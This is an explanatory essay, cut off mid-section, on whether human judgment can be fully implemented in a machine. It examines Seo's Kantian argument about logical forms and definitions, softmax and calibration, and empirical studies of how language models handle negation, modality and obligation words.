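# Can human judgment be fully implemented in a machine?

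## What would it mean to implement human judgment functionally?

Human judgment is the capacity to decide that something is so, or that something ought to be done. Since the first digital computers, philosophers and computer scientists have argued about whether a machine could take over all of it. In their 1955 proposal for the summer project that gave artificial intelligence its name, John McCarthy, Marvin Minsky and two colleagues conjectured that every feature of intelligence can be "so precisely described that a machine can be made to simulate it" (quoted in Rapaport, *Will AI Succeed?*, 2022).

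Much of the later dispute is about the first half of that conjecture. Critics argue that nobody can describe judgment precisely enough, because concepts have no complete definitions and people cannot fully explain the judgments they make. Their opponents reply that a machine needs no such description if it can learn from what people do. Comparing these arguments first requires establishing what counts as judgment, what counts as implementing it, and what "completely" adds.

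### An act and an ability

The word "judgment" can mean an act or an ability. A commuter performs the act when she looks at a dark sky and decides that it is going to rain. Her conclusion is true or false, and other people can accept or dispute it. Philosophers also count it as judgment if she decides that she ought to go back for an umbrella. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Kant's Theory of Judgment* separates "cognitive" judgments, which are true or false, from "practical" ones, which express a choice about what to do.

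Immanuel Kant, the eighteenth-century German philosopher whose account of judgment recurs in much of this debate, called the power of judgment "the faculty of subsuming under rules", meaning the ability to determine whether a given thing falls under a given rule. A doctor uses this ability to make a diagnosis. A textbook describes measles as a fever with a cough, red eyes and a rash that spreads down from the face. When a child has a mild fever and some faint spots behind the ears, the doctor has to determine whether the spots are the rash that the textbook describes. A student who has memorized the description may still get this wrong.

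In people, the act of judging and the ability to judge usually go together. When the doctor tells the parents that their child has measles, she performs the act, and the act is only as good as the ability behind it. A machine might have one without the other. A program that sorts photographs of rashes into two piles does something like fitting cases to a concept. In *Unexplainability of Artificial Intelligence Judgments and Functional Implementation in Kant's Perspective*, the most direct statement of the case against full implementation, Seo (2024) asks whether such output also asserts anything, and if so what.

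### What "function" means

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Functionalism* (2004), functionalism holds that what makes something a thought, a desire or a pain is the role it plays in the system it belongs to, whatever that system is made of. That role consists of what causes the state, which other states it leads to, and what behaviour it produces. People already think of ordinary tools this way, since a mouse trap is anything that traps mice. In the encyclopedia's deliberately simple example, pain tends to be caused by bodily injury and to produce anxiety, the belief that something is wrong with the body, and the desire to be rid of the pain. It also makes the sufferer wince or moan, unless some stronger desire interferes. On this theory, any creature with an inner state that does all this is in pain, whether the state is a pattern of firing nerves or something in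 silicon. Philosophers call this multiple realisation.

The inner states matter because a belief leads to behaviour only together with other beliefs and desires. Behaviourists, the functionalists' predecessors, had tried to translate talk of the mind into talk of behaviour alone, so that believing it will rain would just be a tendency to take an umbrella. But someone who enjoys singing in the rain may believe it is coming and leave the umbrella at home, and a good actor can show every sign of a pain he does not feel.

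Hilary Putnam's early version of functionalism compared a mind to a machine with a table of instructions. Each line of the table has the form "if the machine is in state S1 and receives input I, it goes into state S2 and produces output O." On this view, believing that it will rain is a disposition to take an umbrella if one is also in the state of wanting to stay dry. Most functionalists of this school put probabilities in the table, so that the same state and input can lead to different results.

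David Lewis, building on a technique of Frank Ramsey's, gave the version that most functionalists now use. It joins everything a theory of the mind claims about pain and related mental states into one long sentence, then replaces each mental word with a variable. The result says roughly that there are states x, y, z and w such that injury tends to cause x, and x tends to produce y, z and w and also wincing or moaning. A creature has these mental states if something inside it fits the pattern, and the pattern defines all the mental words together.

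The same approach applies to judgment. The role of the judgment that it will rain includes the evidence that prompts it, the conclusions it supports, the plans it changes and what the person says when asked. A functional implementation is a system that performs this role.

One can ask for such a system without being a functionalist. Functionalists claim that anything that performs the role of a mental state has that state. The best-known attack on that claim is John Searle's Chinese Room, a thought experiment about a man who answers in Chinese by following rules but understands no Chinese. Seo sets this dispute aside and asks how far a machine can match the function of human judgment, whatever kind of thing the machine is. He points out that a car and a pair of legs both perform the function of locomotion, and nobody concludes that they are the same kind of thing.

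Functionalism by itself also does not imply that a computer could implement judgment. There might be roles that no computation can fill, a possibility that *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026) explicitly leaves open. *Against Coercion* (2026), by contrast, applies Lewis's view to present-day language models, but without assuming that every mental state is computational. The claim that a digital machine can implement judgment therefore needs the further premise that judgment's role is computable.

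### Same answer, same steps

Suppose two people multiply 12 by 13. Anna has memorised every product up to 20 times 20, so she recalls the answer, 156. Ben uses the school method, multiplying 12 by 3 to get 36 and 12 by 10 to get 120, then adding them to get 156. Anna and Ben are input-output equivalent for the products Anna has memorised, because they give the same answer to each one, but they are not process equivalent, because they reach those answers by different kinds of steps.

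Anna and Ben are also equivalent only over a limited range. Ben can work out that 24 times 37 is 888, but Anna cannot answer because she has no entry to recall. A third person, Carla, can, unlike Anna, work out every product that Ben can, but she splits the numbers differently. She gets 12 times 13, for example, by adding 12 to 144.

The difference between the two kinds of equivalence depends on what counts as a response. If Ben forgets to shift his second row one place to the left, he adds 36 and 12 and answers 48. If Anna makes a mistake, she is more likely to recall a neighbouring entry such as 144. An observer who records mistakes and response times, or who asks "how did you get that?", can often tell Anna and Ben apart. Requiring an imitation to match more of a person's behaviour therefore leaves fewer processes that could produce that behaviour.

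Some four decades ago, the cognitive scientist Zenon Pylyshyn distinguished "weak" from "strong" equivalence. In *Process-Constituted Intelligence*, Richardson, Varlet and colleagues (2026) point out that the Turing test, in which a machine tries to pass for a human in conversation, checks only weak equivalence. They find strong equivalence too demanding because it requires the same step-by-step procedure running on the same basic operations, and a neural network trained on text is unlikely to share either with a brain. They propose a middle grade of equivalence, which compares systems on seven features of how they work, including whether a system tries things and revises them, recognises a badly posed problem, and decides for itself which problems are worth pursuing.

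*Gradual Cognitive Externalization* (2026) defends a more permissive standard, under which a system only has to match the behaviour. This standard still rules out a system that memorises its examples and cannot go beyond them, so Anna would fail and Carla would pass.

"Complete" could refer to either kind of equivalence. On the input-output reading, a complete implementation of judgment gives the responses a person would give in every situation a person could meet, including those no one has thought to test. On the process reading, it must also reach those responses by human steps. The input-output reading fits the dispute better, because Seo describes the researchers' task as making human and machine functionally indistinguishable, and because the process reading, taken strictly, excludes too much. Seo borrows an example from the philosopher Johannes Hessen in which several people judge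 that an elephant has four legs. One pictures a running elephant, while another, who has never seen an elephant, pictures some other four-legged animal. They reach the same judgment by different steps. If completeness required identical steps, one person would be an incomplete implementation of another. This objection doesn't apply to a coarse process standard such as the seven features, so anyone who thinks that matching responses leaves out something important can still use the process reading.

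The input-output reading is also underspecified, because people disagree with each other, and the same doctor may read the same scan differently on different days. "The responses a person would give" therefore has to mean either the responses of one particular person or a range of responses like that found among competent people. Putnam's probabilistic tables allow for this variation, as do language models.

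### How neural networks and language models work

A neural network is a program whose behaviour comes mostly from examples. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes it as layers of simple processing units, called neurons after the brain cells that loosely inspired them. Each connection between units has a numerical strength, called a weight. An input such as a photograph enters the first layer as a list of numbers, and each layer combines the numbers it receives and passes the results on. In a network that handles images, early layers may come to detect edges and later ones faces or whole objects, without anyone writing these detectors by hand.

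A network's weights come from training. Suppose a network has to label pictures as dog, cat or fox, and gives one picture the raw scores 2, 1 and 0. The softmax function turns these scores into positive numbers that add up to 1, by raising e (about 2.718) to the power of each score and dividing each result by their total. Here it gives 67% for dog, 24% for cat and 9% for fox. If the picture shows a cat, the training algorithm changes every weight a little in the direction that would have raised the figure for cat, then moves on to the next picture. After a very large number of such corrections, the network usually labels new pictures well too, although no one has given it a definition of a cat.

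A large language model (LLM) is a neural network that learns in this way from text to predict the next token, a word or piece of a word. In Seo's example, a model given the phrase "This morning I ate" assigns a high probability to "breakfast" and spreads the rest over tens of thousands of alternatives. In training, the penalty for each prediction is minus the logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. The penalty is about 0.7 for a probability of one half and about 3 for a probability of one in twenty. Lowering the average penalty over an enormous body of text forces the weights to encode grammar, facts, and a good deal about how people argue and decide.

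To produce text, the system picks a token according to the probabilities, adds it to the input and runs the model again, so the same question can get different answers. *Six misconceptions about large language models* warns against picturing the model as a table of canned completions, since most of what it writes recombines patterns from many sources. Developers train the model further on sample answers and on people's ratings of its replies. This changes the same weights that hold its knowledge, so the later training can't simply be removed like a filter. Developers may also connect the model to search engines or other software, whose results go back into its input, and its token predictions then select actions as well as words.

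Training of this kind doesn't need the precise description that the Dartmouth proposal called for. It also bears on the two kinds of equivalence, because the next-token penalty depends only on the model's output. The penalty neither requires nor forbids human steps, so how the model produces its output has to be investigated separately. Many recent models write out intermediate reasoning before they answer, but Richardson and colleagues cite findings that this text is a partial and unreliable record of the computation that produced the answer.

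*Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) reports that current models pass the Turing test and many other behavioural tests, but that small changes to a task can cause them to make mistakes. These models go far beyond Anna's table, but they don't respond as a person would in every situation.

### Three questions about a complete implementation

People who ask whether a machine could fully implement judgment may be asking whether such a system is possible at all (existence), whether anyone could build or train it (attainability), or whether anyone who had the system could establish that it left nothing out (verifiability).

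Arithmetic again shows how the answers can differ. Suppose someone multiplies two well-chosen 300-digit primes and publishes only the product. No publicly known method would let an ordinary computer find the two factors within a lifetime, but anyone who received them could check them in a moment by multiplying. The factors exist and are verifiable, but for practical purposes they are not attainable.

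A program can also work correctly without its user being able to verify that it does. Suppose someone writes an error-free program to multiply any two 20-digit numbers. There are nearly 10^40 possible pairs, so a user who can only feed it numbers will never establish that it is right about all of them. A programmer who reads the code might be able to prove it correct, so verifiability depends on what an investigator has access to. With neural networks, reading the weights is so far a poor substitute for reading code. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that the inner workings of models remain poorly understood, and that pre-release test results do not reliably predict how a system performs in real use.

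If a complete implementation of human judgment cannot exist, nobody can build one. This is the only case where a "no" to one question implies a "no" to another. Even if a complete implementation cannot exist, people might still know whether a given candidate succeeds, because a proof of impossibility would show that every candidate falls short.

Several well-known claims turn out to be narrower once the questions are separated. Seo concludes that no definitive criterion exists for verifying that a machine has implemented a concept. This is a claim about verification, and showing that such a machine is impossible would take a further argument. Richardson and colleagues call Pylyshyn's strict standard unattainable for AI, but their claim is about building a machine that matches human processes, and it doesn't rule out one that matches human responses.

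Rapaport's optimism is also limited. He argues that nobody has yet found anything in logic or mathematics that would make AI fail, but this does not show that a complete implementation is possible. He also does not promise that people could build one, and he adds, paraphrasing the philosopher Georges Rey, that he does not mean the necessary programs would be easy to construct.

### The two positions

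The negative position is that no artificial system can implement human judgment completely. People cannot fully define the concepts they judge with or fully explain their judgments, so a machine's makers have no complete specification to build from and no definitive standard to check it against.

Functionalists hold that judgment is whatever plays a certain role, so a system that plays the whole role implements judgment, no matter what it is made of. A rich enough model could learn to play that role from what people do, without a complete definition of any concept or a complete explanation of any judgment.

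## How does the argument from Kant run?

Seo argues from two claims in Kant's *Critique of Pure Reason* (1781), one about the logical forms that judgments take and one about definitions. He does not number his steps, but in order they are roughly these:

1. Every human judgment has a definite form under each of four headings: quantity, quality, relation and modality.
2. To explain a judgment fully, one has to say which forms it has.
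3. A machine's output is a number, and one number fits several forms under each heading.
4. Turning the number into a probability does not reveal the form. It only makes people read every output as a judgment that something is possible.
5. So nobody can fully explain a machine's judgments.
6. Language models do write sentences. But nobody has a complete definition of any word, and so nobody knows any word's complete function.
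7. A model can use a word fluently while parts of the word's function are missing.
8. So no definitive criterion exists for verifying that a machine has implemented the function of a word.

Seo never quite states the second premise, but he comes close when he suggests that researchers in explainable AI, who try to make the reasons for a machine's outputs comprehensible, may be looking for all the features in Kant's table of judgments. The list contains two arguments, because lines 6 to 8 do not depend on lines 1 to 5. Rejecting Kant's table as obsolete therefore does not answer the argument about words.

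### Kant's table of judgments

Kant thought that logic can sort judgments without regard to what they are about. To use Seo's examples, a judgment takes one of three forms under each heading whether it concerns apples or planets.

| Heading | Forms | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Quantity | Universal, particular, singular | "All humans are mortal"; "Some animals are mammals"; "Socrates is wise" |
| Quality | Affirmative, negative, infinite | "The apple is red"; "The apple is not red"; "The apple is non-red" |
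| Relation | Categorical, hypothetical, disjunctive | "The ball is round"; "If it rains, the ground gets wet"; "It is either day or night" |
| Modality | Problematic, assertoric, apodictic | "It might be raining"; "It is raining"; "It must be raining, given the conditions" |

"All humans are mortal" is universal, affirmative, categorical and assertoric at once. The infinite judgment is probably the least familiar of the twelve forms. "The apple is not red" denies something of the apple, while the infinite judgment "the apple is non-red" places it in the unlimited class of things that are not red. Ordinary logic treats the two as equivalent, but Kant distinguished them because the second still affirms a predicate, though a very uninformative one.

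Unlike the other headings, modality "contributes nothing to the content of the judgment", as Kant put it. Seo illustrates this with the judgments that water can boil, is boiling, and must boil at 100 degrees. The content stays the same, and only the thinker's attitude changes, from taking it as possible to taking it as actual and then as necessary.

From this table Kant derived twelve "categories", such as cause and substance, which he thought people bring to experience rather than find in it. Someone who watches one billiard ball hit another sees both balls move, but doesn't see the cause itself. Seo says it is unclear which categories should guide the reading of a machine's output, so he sets them aside and argues from the logical forms alone. He also grants that Kant's system is imperfect and that the table covers only sentences that are true or false, which leaves out orders and exclamations.

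### Reading a classifier's 0 or 1

A network might output 1 when a picture contains a human face and 0 when it does not. Seo asks which judgment the 1 expresses. It could be "this image has a human face", "some images of this type have one" or "all images of this type have one", so the judgment's quantity is unclear. The quality of the 0 is unclear too. It might mean that the image does not have a human face, which is a negative judgment, or that the image has a nonhuman face, which he counts as an infinite judgment.

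His example for relation is a network that labels pictures as car, dog or cat. When the network outputs "dog", it may have made the simple judgment that the image shows a dog. It may have applied a conditional, such as "if these features are present, there is a dog". Or it may have ruled out car and cat and settled on dog because nothing else was left. In that last case, the network could be right without having any concept of a dog.

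Seo's example for modality is the logical operation XOR, which gives "true" when exactly one of its two inputs is true. A person who works out an XOR problem sees that the answer must follow. A network trained on the same inputs and outputs might be doing logic (necessity), estimating which answer is more likely (possibility), or assigning the input to a class (actuality). Seo calls this overlap of forms "AI's uncertainty", after the uncertainty principle in quantum mechanics.

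A human judge can be just as hard to interpret. Suppose a photo agency pays someone to press a green button for pictures with a human face and a red one for the rest. The buttons make it impossible to tell from a single red press whether she judged that the picture has no human face, that it has a nonhuman one, or that it probably has no human face. Her employer can resolve the ambiguity by asking her, and a network's developers can resolve some of it by showing the network more pictures.

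If the network outputs 0 for an empty beach, which has no face at all, then its 0 does not mean "this image has a nonhuman face". If its output differs between two pictures of the same type, that output is not a claim about all pictures of that type. To test whether the car-dog-cat network recognises dogs only by ruling out cars and cats, the developers could show it bicycles, teapots and trees. If it does, it should label most of these as dogs. A single bicycle would prove little, because the network has to give every picture one of its three labels.

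Such tests rule out some readings but sometimes leave more than one. Two networks might give the same answer for every picture, even though one works by elimination and the other by features. They would then be input-output equivalent but not process equivalent, and a complete implementation in the input-output sense does not require anyone to determine which network uses which process.

Seo's argument is stronger on what a classifier leaves out. A system that can only output 0 or 1 cannot distinguish "it is" from "it must be", or express an "if". It therefore implements very little of human judgment, and training it on more pictures will not change that. But the argument extends to other machines only if their outputs are equally limited.

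### The softmax argument

Most classifiers output percentages. In Seo's example a network gives a picture 37% for "dog" and 63% for "cat". Softmax produces these figures from the network's raw scores. If c is the score for cat and d the score for dog, then

p(cat) = e^c / (e^c + e^d) = 1 / (1 + e^(d − c))

Only the gap between the scores matters. A gap of about 0.53 gives 63% for cat, whether the scores are 0.53 and 0 or 10.53 and 10.

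People read the result as "this is possibly a cat", and Seo thinks they have to. Since modality adds nothing to a judgment's content, anyone can put a judgment into the "possibly" form without knowing what sort of judgment it was. He argues that softmax does this to every judgment. Even the plain statement that an object is falling becomes the statement that it might be falling, with a probability of 70%. He considers the reply that necessary truths could get 100%, but objects that the possible, the actual and the necessary are different and cannot all be treated as possibility.

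The objection is sound. Someone who has seen her neighbour's birth certificate can be certain that he was born on a Tuesday, but it was not necessary that he be born on that day. Some possibilities also have no number attached, such as Seo's example "We can draw a circle".

However, if a probability is not a possibility judgment, then softmax does not turn outputs into possibility judgments. In the example, the picture could show a dog and it could show a cat. The percentages also indicate that a cat is likelier, which a judgment of bare possibility does not. Softmax also never changes the order of the scores. The developers could delete it after training and have the network report the label with the highest raw score, and the network would still answer "cat". If that answer is a plain assertion without softmax, it is hard to see why adding softmax would make it less than an assertion.

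What the 63% means depends on training. Suppose that of all the pictures that share the features the network uses here, 63 in every 100 show cats. If the network gives cat the probability p on all these pictures, and its penalty is logarithmic like a language model's, the average penalty is

−0.63 ln p − 0.37 ln(1 − p)

This comes to about 0.92 if p is 0.9, and 0.69 if p is 0.5. It is lowest, at 0.66, when p is 0.63, so training pushes p towards the observed frequency. When a network's figures also match the frequencies on new pictures, engineers call it calibrated, and its 63% can be read as a claim about how often pictures like this one show cats. That claim is true or false, so in Kant's terms it is an assertoric judgment about a frequency.

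Networks are not automatically calibrated, and large ones are often overconfident. A common remedy is to divide all the scores by a constant chosen using pictures held back from training. Dividing by 2, for example, would shrink the gap of 0.53 to 0.27 and lower the figure for cat to 57%.

In *False Fixed Points*, Okutomi (2025) takes from Kant the idea that one should judge only when the conditions for judging are met, and studies errors that language models make with high stated confidence. In three models, confident wrong answers were not systematically more sensitive to small disturbances of the model's internal state than confident right ones. Prompts that told the models to criticise themselves and abstain when in doubt reduced the confident errors, but the models also answered less often. So neither high stated confidence nor an answer that stays the same under small disturbances shows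 that a judgment is warranted, and a calibrated network is reliable only on average, over many pictures.

### The next word and the sentence

Seo extends the softmax argument to language models, but these models' percentages are about the next word, not about whether a statement is true. Suppose a model is continuing the text "All humans are mortal and Socrates is human, so Socrates" and gives 60% to "must" and 30% to "is". The 60% is the probability that "must" comes next, not the probability that Socrates is mortal.

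If the system picks "must", it will probably write that Socrates must be mortal, which is an apodictic judgment. If it picks "is", the sentence will be assertoric. A model could also give "might" a 99% probability while writing that it might rain, and that high probability would not make rain any more certain. People can read the form of the finished sentence from its modal word and from words like "all", "not" and "if", just as they would if a person had written it.

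Seo partly accepts this. He notes that systems that caption photographs, or explain their answers, supply a subject and a predicate. The premise that a machine's output is a bare number therefore fails for the systems closest to human judgment. He could still reply that a parrot can say "must". A word like "must" has a role in human judgment because it changes what people conclude and do, and a model might produce the word without it affecting the model's conclusions or actions in that way.

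### Do language models use the forms they write?

Researchers have tested this most directly for negation. In *How Language Models Process Negation*, Zhou, Zhou and colleagues (2026) gave six models 648 pairs of unfinished sentences, such as "An animal that is an amphibian is a" and the same sentence with "not". They compared the models' scores for two candidate answers, one right for each version. Without the negation, the models scored the right answer higher 92% to 97% of the time. With it, they did so only 45% to 58% of the time, which is close to chance, and produced completions like "An animal that cannot fly is a bird".

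Yet adding "not" shifted the scores in the right direction in 95% to 98% of the pairs. The models were processing the negation, but something later in the computation was overriding it. Zhou and colleagues traced the problem to attention, which moves information from one word to another in a network. In the later layers, attention was promoting words that merely tend to occur together, like "fly" and "bird". Switching off attention in those layers raised accuracy on negated sentences from 50.5% to 67.8% for Llama 3.1 and from 45.2% to 65.9% for Mistral.

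They also looked at how two of the models handle "not" and found two mechanisms working together. One suppresses the concept that follows, so that "not gas" lowers the scores of words related to gas. The other, more prominent mechanism builds a new representation that raises the scores of "solid" and "liquid". The first resembles Kant's negative judgment and the second his infinite judgment, although "solid or liquid" is more specific than "non-gas". The resemblance is loose, but it suggests that investigators can answer Seo's question about the quality of a machine's judgment, at least if they can look inside the machine.

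A smaller study of a much older model, *Interpreting Negation in GPT-2* (2026), also attributes much of the model's handling of negation to a few attention components. But disabling them had opposite effects on two test sets, so the finding may not hold across different kinds of sentences.

For modality, Lepori, Hu and colleagues (2025) asked in *Is This Just Fantasy?* whether models represent the difference between what is probable, improbable, impossible and inconceivable. For example, chilling a drink with ice is probable, with snow improbable, with fire physically impossible, and with "yesterday" inconceivable, because it makes no sense. They recorded a model's internal activity for pairs of such sentences, say a probable and an impossible one, and averaged the differences within the pairs. The average gave a direction in the model's internal space, which they used to classify new pairs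 from other datasets.

In models with at least two billion weights, the method matched or beat classification by the probability the model assigned to each whole sentence, sometimes by a wide margin. People also disagreed more about sentences that fell between the clusters. Output probabilities carry some of the same information, since *Shades of Zero* (2025) found that they separate the four categories in its own materials. But looking only at the probabilities can miss distinctions that the model has made, which counts against treating softmax as a summary of a model's judgment. This helps less with Kant's modality, which concerns the thinker's attitude to a fixed content, because whether fire can chill a drink is part of what the sentence is about.

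Hasan, Greff and Grissom (2026) tested something closer to that attitude in *Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators*. They gave 29 models 14,320 yes-or-no questions about "might", "probably" and "must", including some with "if" and "or". For instance, if Savir will probably be at the party, it follows that he might be there, but not that he certainly will. They scored each model separately on the questions whose right answer was "yes" and on those whose right answer was "no", and kept the lower score. A model that always answers "yes" gets 0, and one that guesses at random gets 0.5.

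Only nine models scored above 0.5. The largest version of Google's Gemma 4 scored highest, at 0.675, and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 scored 0.570. One very small model answered "yes" to nearly everything. Accuracy also depended heavily on how the questions were worded. Opus 4.7 answered correctly 78% of the time when a question contained "incorrect" or "invalid", but only 21% of the time when it contained "not correct" or "not valid". Hasan and colleagues point out that "Is it not correct that...?" can sound like a request for agreement, so some of those wrong answers may come from reasonable readings of an ambiguous question.

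The scoring also treats a conclusion that doesn't follow from the premise as if it were false. "Savir might be at the party" leaves open whether he probably will be, but the benchmark counts "yes" as the right answer to "Is it false that he will probably be there?" Questions that ask whether the inference is valid or invalid avoid this confusion. Gemma 4 scored 100% on those questions after rounding, and Opus 4.7 scored 84%. Some other models did worse with this wording than with "true" and "false", so the flaw explains only part of the poor results.

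Hasan and colleagues also turned off step-by-step reasoning wherever they could, so they measured the models' immediate answers. Reasoning in steps can greatly improve small models' accuracy. In *Normative Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2025), an eight-billion-weight version of Llama 3.1 got 42% on one set of simple problems about "must" and "might", and 98% when it worked through them in steps. GPT-4o got 100% either way.

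Quantity is hard to test because people use quantity words in different ways. *Quantification and object perception in Multimodal Large Language Models* (2025) explains that "some circles are blue" can mean that some and possibly all of them are, or that some but not all are, and that how many it takes to make "many" depends on the context. *Bears, all bears, and some bears* (2026) uses a clearer case, a table of coloured blocks, and a model has to answer whether all of the blocks are red and whether some are. If most but not all are red, the right answer is "no" for "all" and "yes" for "some". A model that reliably gives both answers is using the two words as different quantities, regardless of what numbers it computes along the way.

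### When "must" means an obligation

"Must" has a second use that Kant's table doesn't cover. "Alex must be at school" can be a conclusion drawn from his empty bedroom or can mean that his parents won't let him stay at home. Judgment includes deciding what ought to be done, so a complete implementation would have to distinguish the two uses.

Başar, Matusevych and colleagues (2026), in *Modal Sense Disambiguation in Language Models*, tested whether seven fairly small models distinguish the senses of "may" and "must". They averaged each model's internal representations of a word in each sense, then checked which average a new occurrence was closer to. When a preceding sentence made the sense clear, the three larger models were right at least 93% of the time. Without such a sentence, two of the three tended to default to the more common sense. In one dataset, GPT-2 was right on 99% of the uses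 of "must" that express obligation but only 8% of those that express a belief. Context did not help the four smallest models, which were trained on far less text, in the same way.

Larger models can make the opposite mistake and classify what people consider advice as obligation. In *Deontological Keyword Bias*, Park, Lee and Choi (2025) added words like "must" and "should" to everyday sentences that express no duty. GPT-4o classified 2% of the original sentences and 98% of the altered ones as expressing an obligation. The added words also affected people's judgments, but less strongly. On a scale from 0 (no obligation) to 5 (clear obligation), people's average rating rose from 1.90 to 3.33, while GPT-4o's rose from 0.10 to 4.90.

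Part of that jump may come from the word "deontic". A linguist might well call "you should take an umbrella" deontic, since "should" is a word of obligation even when nobody is obliged to do anything. When Park and colleagues asked instead whether a sentence "mandates compliance in all cases", GPT-4o answered "yes" for almost none of the everyday sentences, with or without the added words, though several other models still answered "yes". Four worked examples and an instruction to explain the reasoning reduced the average rate of "yes" answers across six models from 88% to 28%. The added words made no consistent difference when the models had to decide whether a duty still held for someone who could not fulfil it. The bias is real, but it depends heavily on the question, and it seems to affect how models label sentences more than how they reason about duties.

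In *The Deontic Gap*, which has not yet been peer reviewed, Hart (2026) compared several collections of human and machine text and found that models consistently use "must", "should" and "have to" less than people do today. He suggests that the models reproduce patterns from the formal writing in their training data.

Together these studies count against the view that a model's "not" or "must" is meaningless, since the words systematically affect what the models compute and conclude. They also show that the words do not yet play quite the same role for models as for people. A functionalist would describe this as a partial implementation. The gaps differ from model to model and shrink with context, examples and reasoning, as one would expect of a partly learned skill.

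### A machine with Kant's forms built in

Language models learn logical forms from text, but an engineer can also build these forms into a system. The computer scientist Richard Evans did this with the Apperception Engine, which he, José Hernández-Orallo and other colleagues described in *Making Sense of Sensory Input* (2021). "Apperception" is Kant's term for how a mind combines separate perceptions into one experience.

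The engine receives a sequence of sensor readings and searches for a program, written in formal logic, that explains them. Suppose a sensor reads on, off, on, off. The engine might produce three rules: the sensor is always either on or off, if it is on at one moment it is off at the next, and if it is off at one moment it is on at the next. The first rule is a disjunctive judgment and the other two are hypothetical judgments. All three are universal, since they hold at every moment. Conditions adapted from Kant require the program to connect all its objects, concepts and moments in a single account. The engine searches for the simplest program that meets these conditions and fits the readings.

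Evans and his colleagues used the engine to predict and fill in missing readings in simple rhythms and tunes, in grids of cells that change by fixed rules, and in the number and letter sequences of intelligence tests. These are small, tidy problems, and the engine is not a complete implementation of judgment. But anyone who reads one of its programs can see which statements are conditional and which are universal. The overlap of forms that Seo finds in a classifier's output therefore comes from a particular way of building machines, not from machine judgment in general.

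### From sentences to words

Seo's second argument doesn't depend on any of this. He grants that a language model can produce a well-formed sentence such as "this ring is gold", and asks whether the model has implemented the words in it. He writes that, according to Kant, a definition of a concept like gold is always incomplete and goes only as far as people need to tell things apart. One person may define gold by its colour, weight and chemical properties, and another by its colour alone. Since neither definition is final, nobody can fix the meaning of the word permanently.

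Seo infers from this that nobody fully understands what the word does, and therefore that nobody has a standard for judging whether a machine does all of it. This inference treats a word's definition as a specification of its function. If people can know what a word does without being able to define it, for instance by using it correctly and correcting each other, they can still have a standard without a definition.

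Even if the inference holds, it applies to people as well as machines. A jeweller has no complete definition of gold either, so by the same reasoning no criterion would show that she has the complete concept. Seo would have to accept that his colleagues' grasp of the concept can no more be verified than a language model's, or explain what makes people different. He cannot easily appeal to what people are made of or to their inner experience, because he sets aside questions about the nature of the mind.

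### The word "I"

The other half of the argument is that fluent speech can hide a missing function. Seo's example is the word "I". Language models use it easily because they have seen it in vast amounts of text, and they can explain the visual side of selfhood in good prose. He argues that they still lack this visual side and describes an experiment to show that it exists.

The experiment, from earlier work by Seo and a colleague, uses video in which a ball and the camera both move past a fixed background of coloured boxes. A network that processes sequences of images had to classify the ball as faster or slower than average. Measuring how far the ball travels across the picture is not enough, since a ball can seem fast because the camera is moving the other way. A second program then highlighted the parts of the image that mattered most for the network's answer. Seo compares the ball and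 the camera to a predator and its prey, and suggests that animals may have developed a sense of self because they had to separate their own motion from that of other things.

It is a reasonable conjecture about evolution, but the experiment gives little support to the argument about machines. Seo tested only one system, an artificial network, which apparently did the task, although he omits the details of its training and gives no accuracy figure. If judging speed from a moving viewpoint is a visual function of the self, the experiment suggests that a machine can have that function. It cannot show that language models lack it, because he did not test one. A text-only model cannot judge the speed of a ball on video because it cannot take video as input. Many current models accept images, and some accept video, so someone could give them the task.

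The task may also not involve a self at all. The boxes do not move, so the network could compare the ball with them. If the ball shifts five pixels to the right between two frames while the boxes shift three to the left, the ball has moved eight pixels to the right relative to the room, ignoring distance. This subtraction gives the right answer without representing the camera as "me". If correcting for the camera's movement counts as a minimal form of self-representation, then many video stabilisers have it too. Seo himself calls it premature to conclude that AI has a function of the self.

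Another difficulty is that people blind from birth use the word "I" as competently as anyone. They use touch, hearing and balance to tell their own movements from those of other things. So either the concept does not require the visual function, or other functions can replace it. In the second case, a machine without vision might have substitutes too.

The argument shows only that a conversation mainly tests what a system can do in conversation. A model that describes how to ride a bicycle has not shown that it can ride one. This is a reason to test other functions too, and the ball-and-camera task is an example of how to test one, but it does not show that some function must always remain hidden.

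### What changed between the versions

Seo has revised the paper several times and changed its conclusion. In the fourth version, from 2025, Seo concluded that a complete functional implementation is "theoretically unattainable". In the 2026 text, Seo concludes only that no definitive criterion exists for verifying such an implementation.

The earlier conclusion needed the premise that nothing can perform a function unless someone can state the function completely. The argument from definitions does not supply that premise, and human beings are a counterexample to it. They judge whether things are gold, and they perform the full function of the word, whatever it is, without anyone having written it down. The later conclusion does not need the premise. It allows that a system might implement everything there is to the word "gold" while its makers remain unable to prove that it does.

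The later text retains traces of the stronger view. Its introduction still describes the search for functions in which machines can never fully match people as a central problem for the philosophy of AI.

The revision also removed an appeal to universal approximation, the theorem that a large enough network can approximate any function in a certain broad class as closely as desired. The bibliography still lists four papers on the theorem, but the discussion no longer cites them. The 2026 text therefore contains no proof that a complete implementation is impossible and no mathematical reason to think one exists.

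## Does implementing a concept require a complete definition of it?

Seo's argument about words starts from the premise that nobody can completely define a concept like gold. Kant and several twentieth-century philosophers give good reasons to accept this for most concepts, though not all. The premise's implications for machines are less clear.

### Kant on gold and circles

Kant sets a high standard for definitions in the *Critique of Pure Reason* (A727–A732). A definition must list enough features to fix the concept and no more, and its boundaries must not depend on further proof.

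Concepts learned from experience do not meet this standard. People use whatever features are enough to tell gold from other things, and new observations add some features and remove others. Kant concluded that people can only "explicate" such a concept, which means spelling out some of what they currently mean by it. He saw little point in defining water, because anyone who wants to know more about water will do experiments rather than study the word.

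He was almost as doubtful about concepts that he thought people have independently of experience, such as cause and right. A philosopher can analyse these, but can never be certain that the analysis is complete.

Mathematical concepts, by contrast, can be completely defined. Defining a circle as all the points in a plane at a given distance from a centre creates the concept, so the concept cannot contain anything the definition leaves out. Seo's paraphrase, that a definition is always incomplete, omits this exception. Some human judgments apply fully defined concepts, such as judging whether 221 is prime. A short program can determine whether any whole number is prime, given enough time and memory.

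A footnote to the same passage also counts against Seo's use of it. Kant writes that philosophy would be in a bad way if people could do nothing with a concept until they had defined it. He thought they could safely use an incomplete definition as far as it went. Courts in his day decided cases even though, as he observed, lawyers were still looking for a definition of right.

### Games, cats and paint

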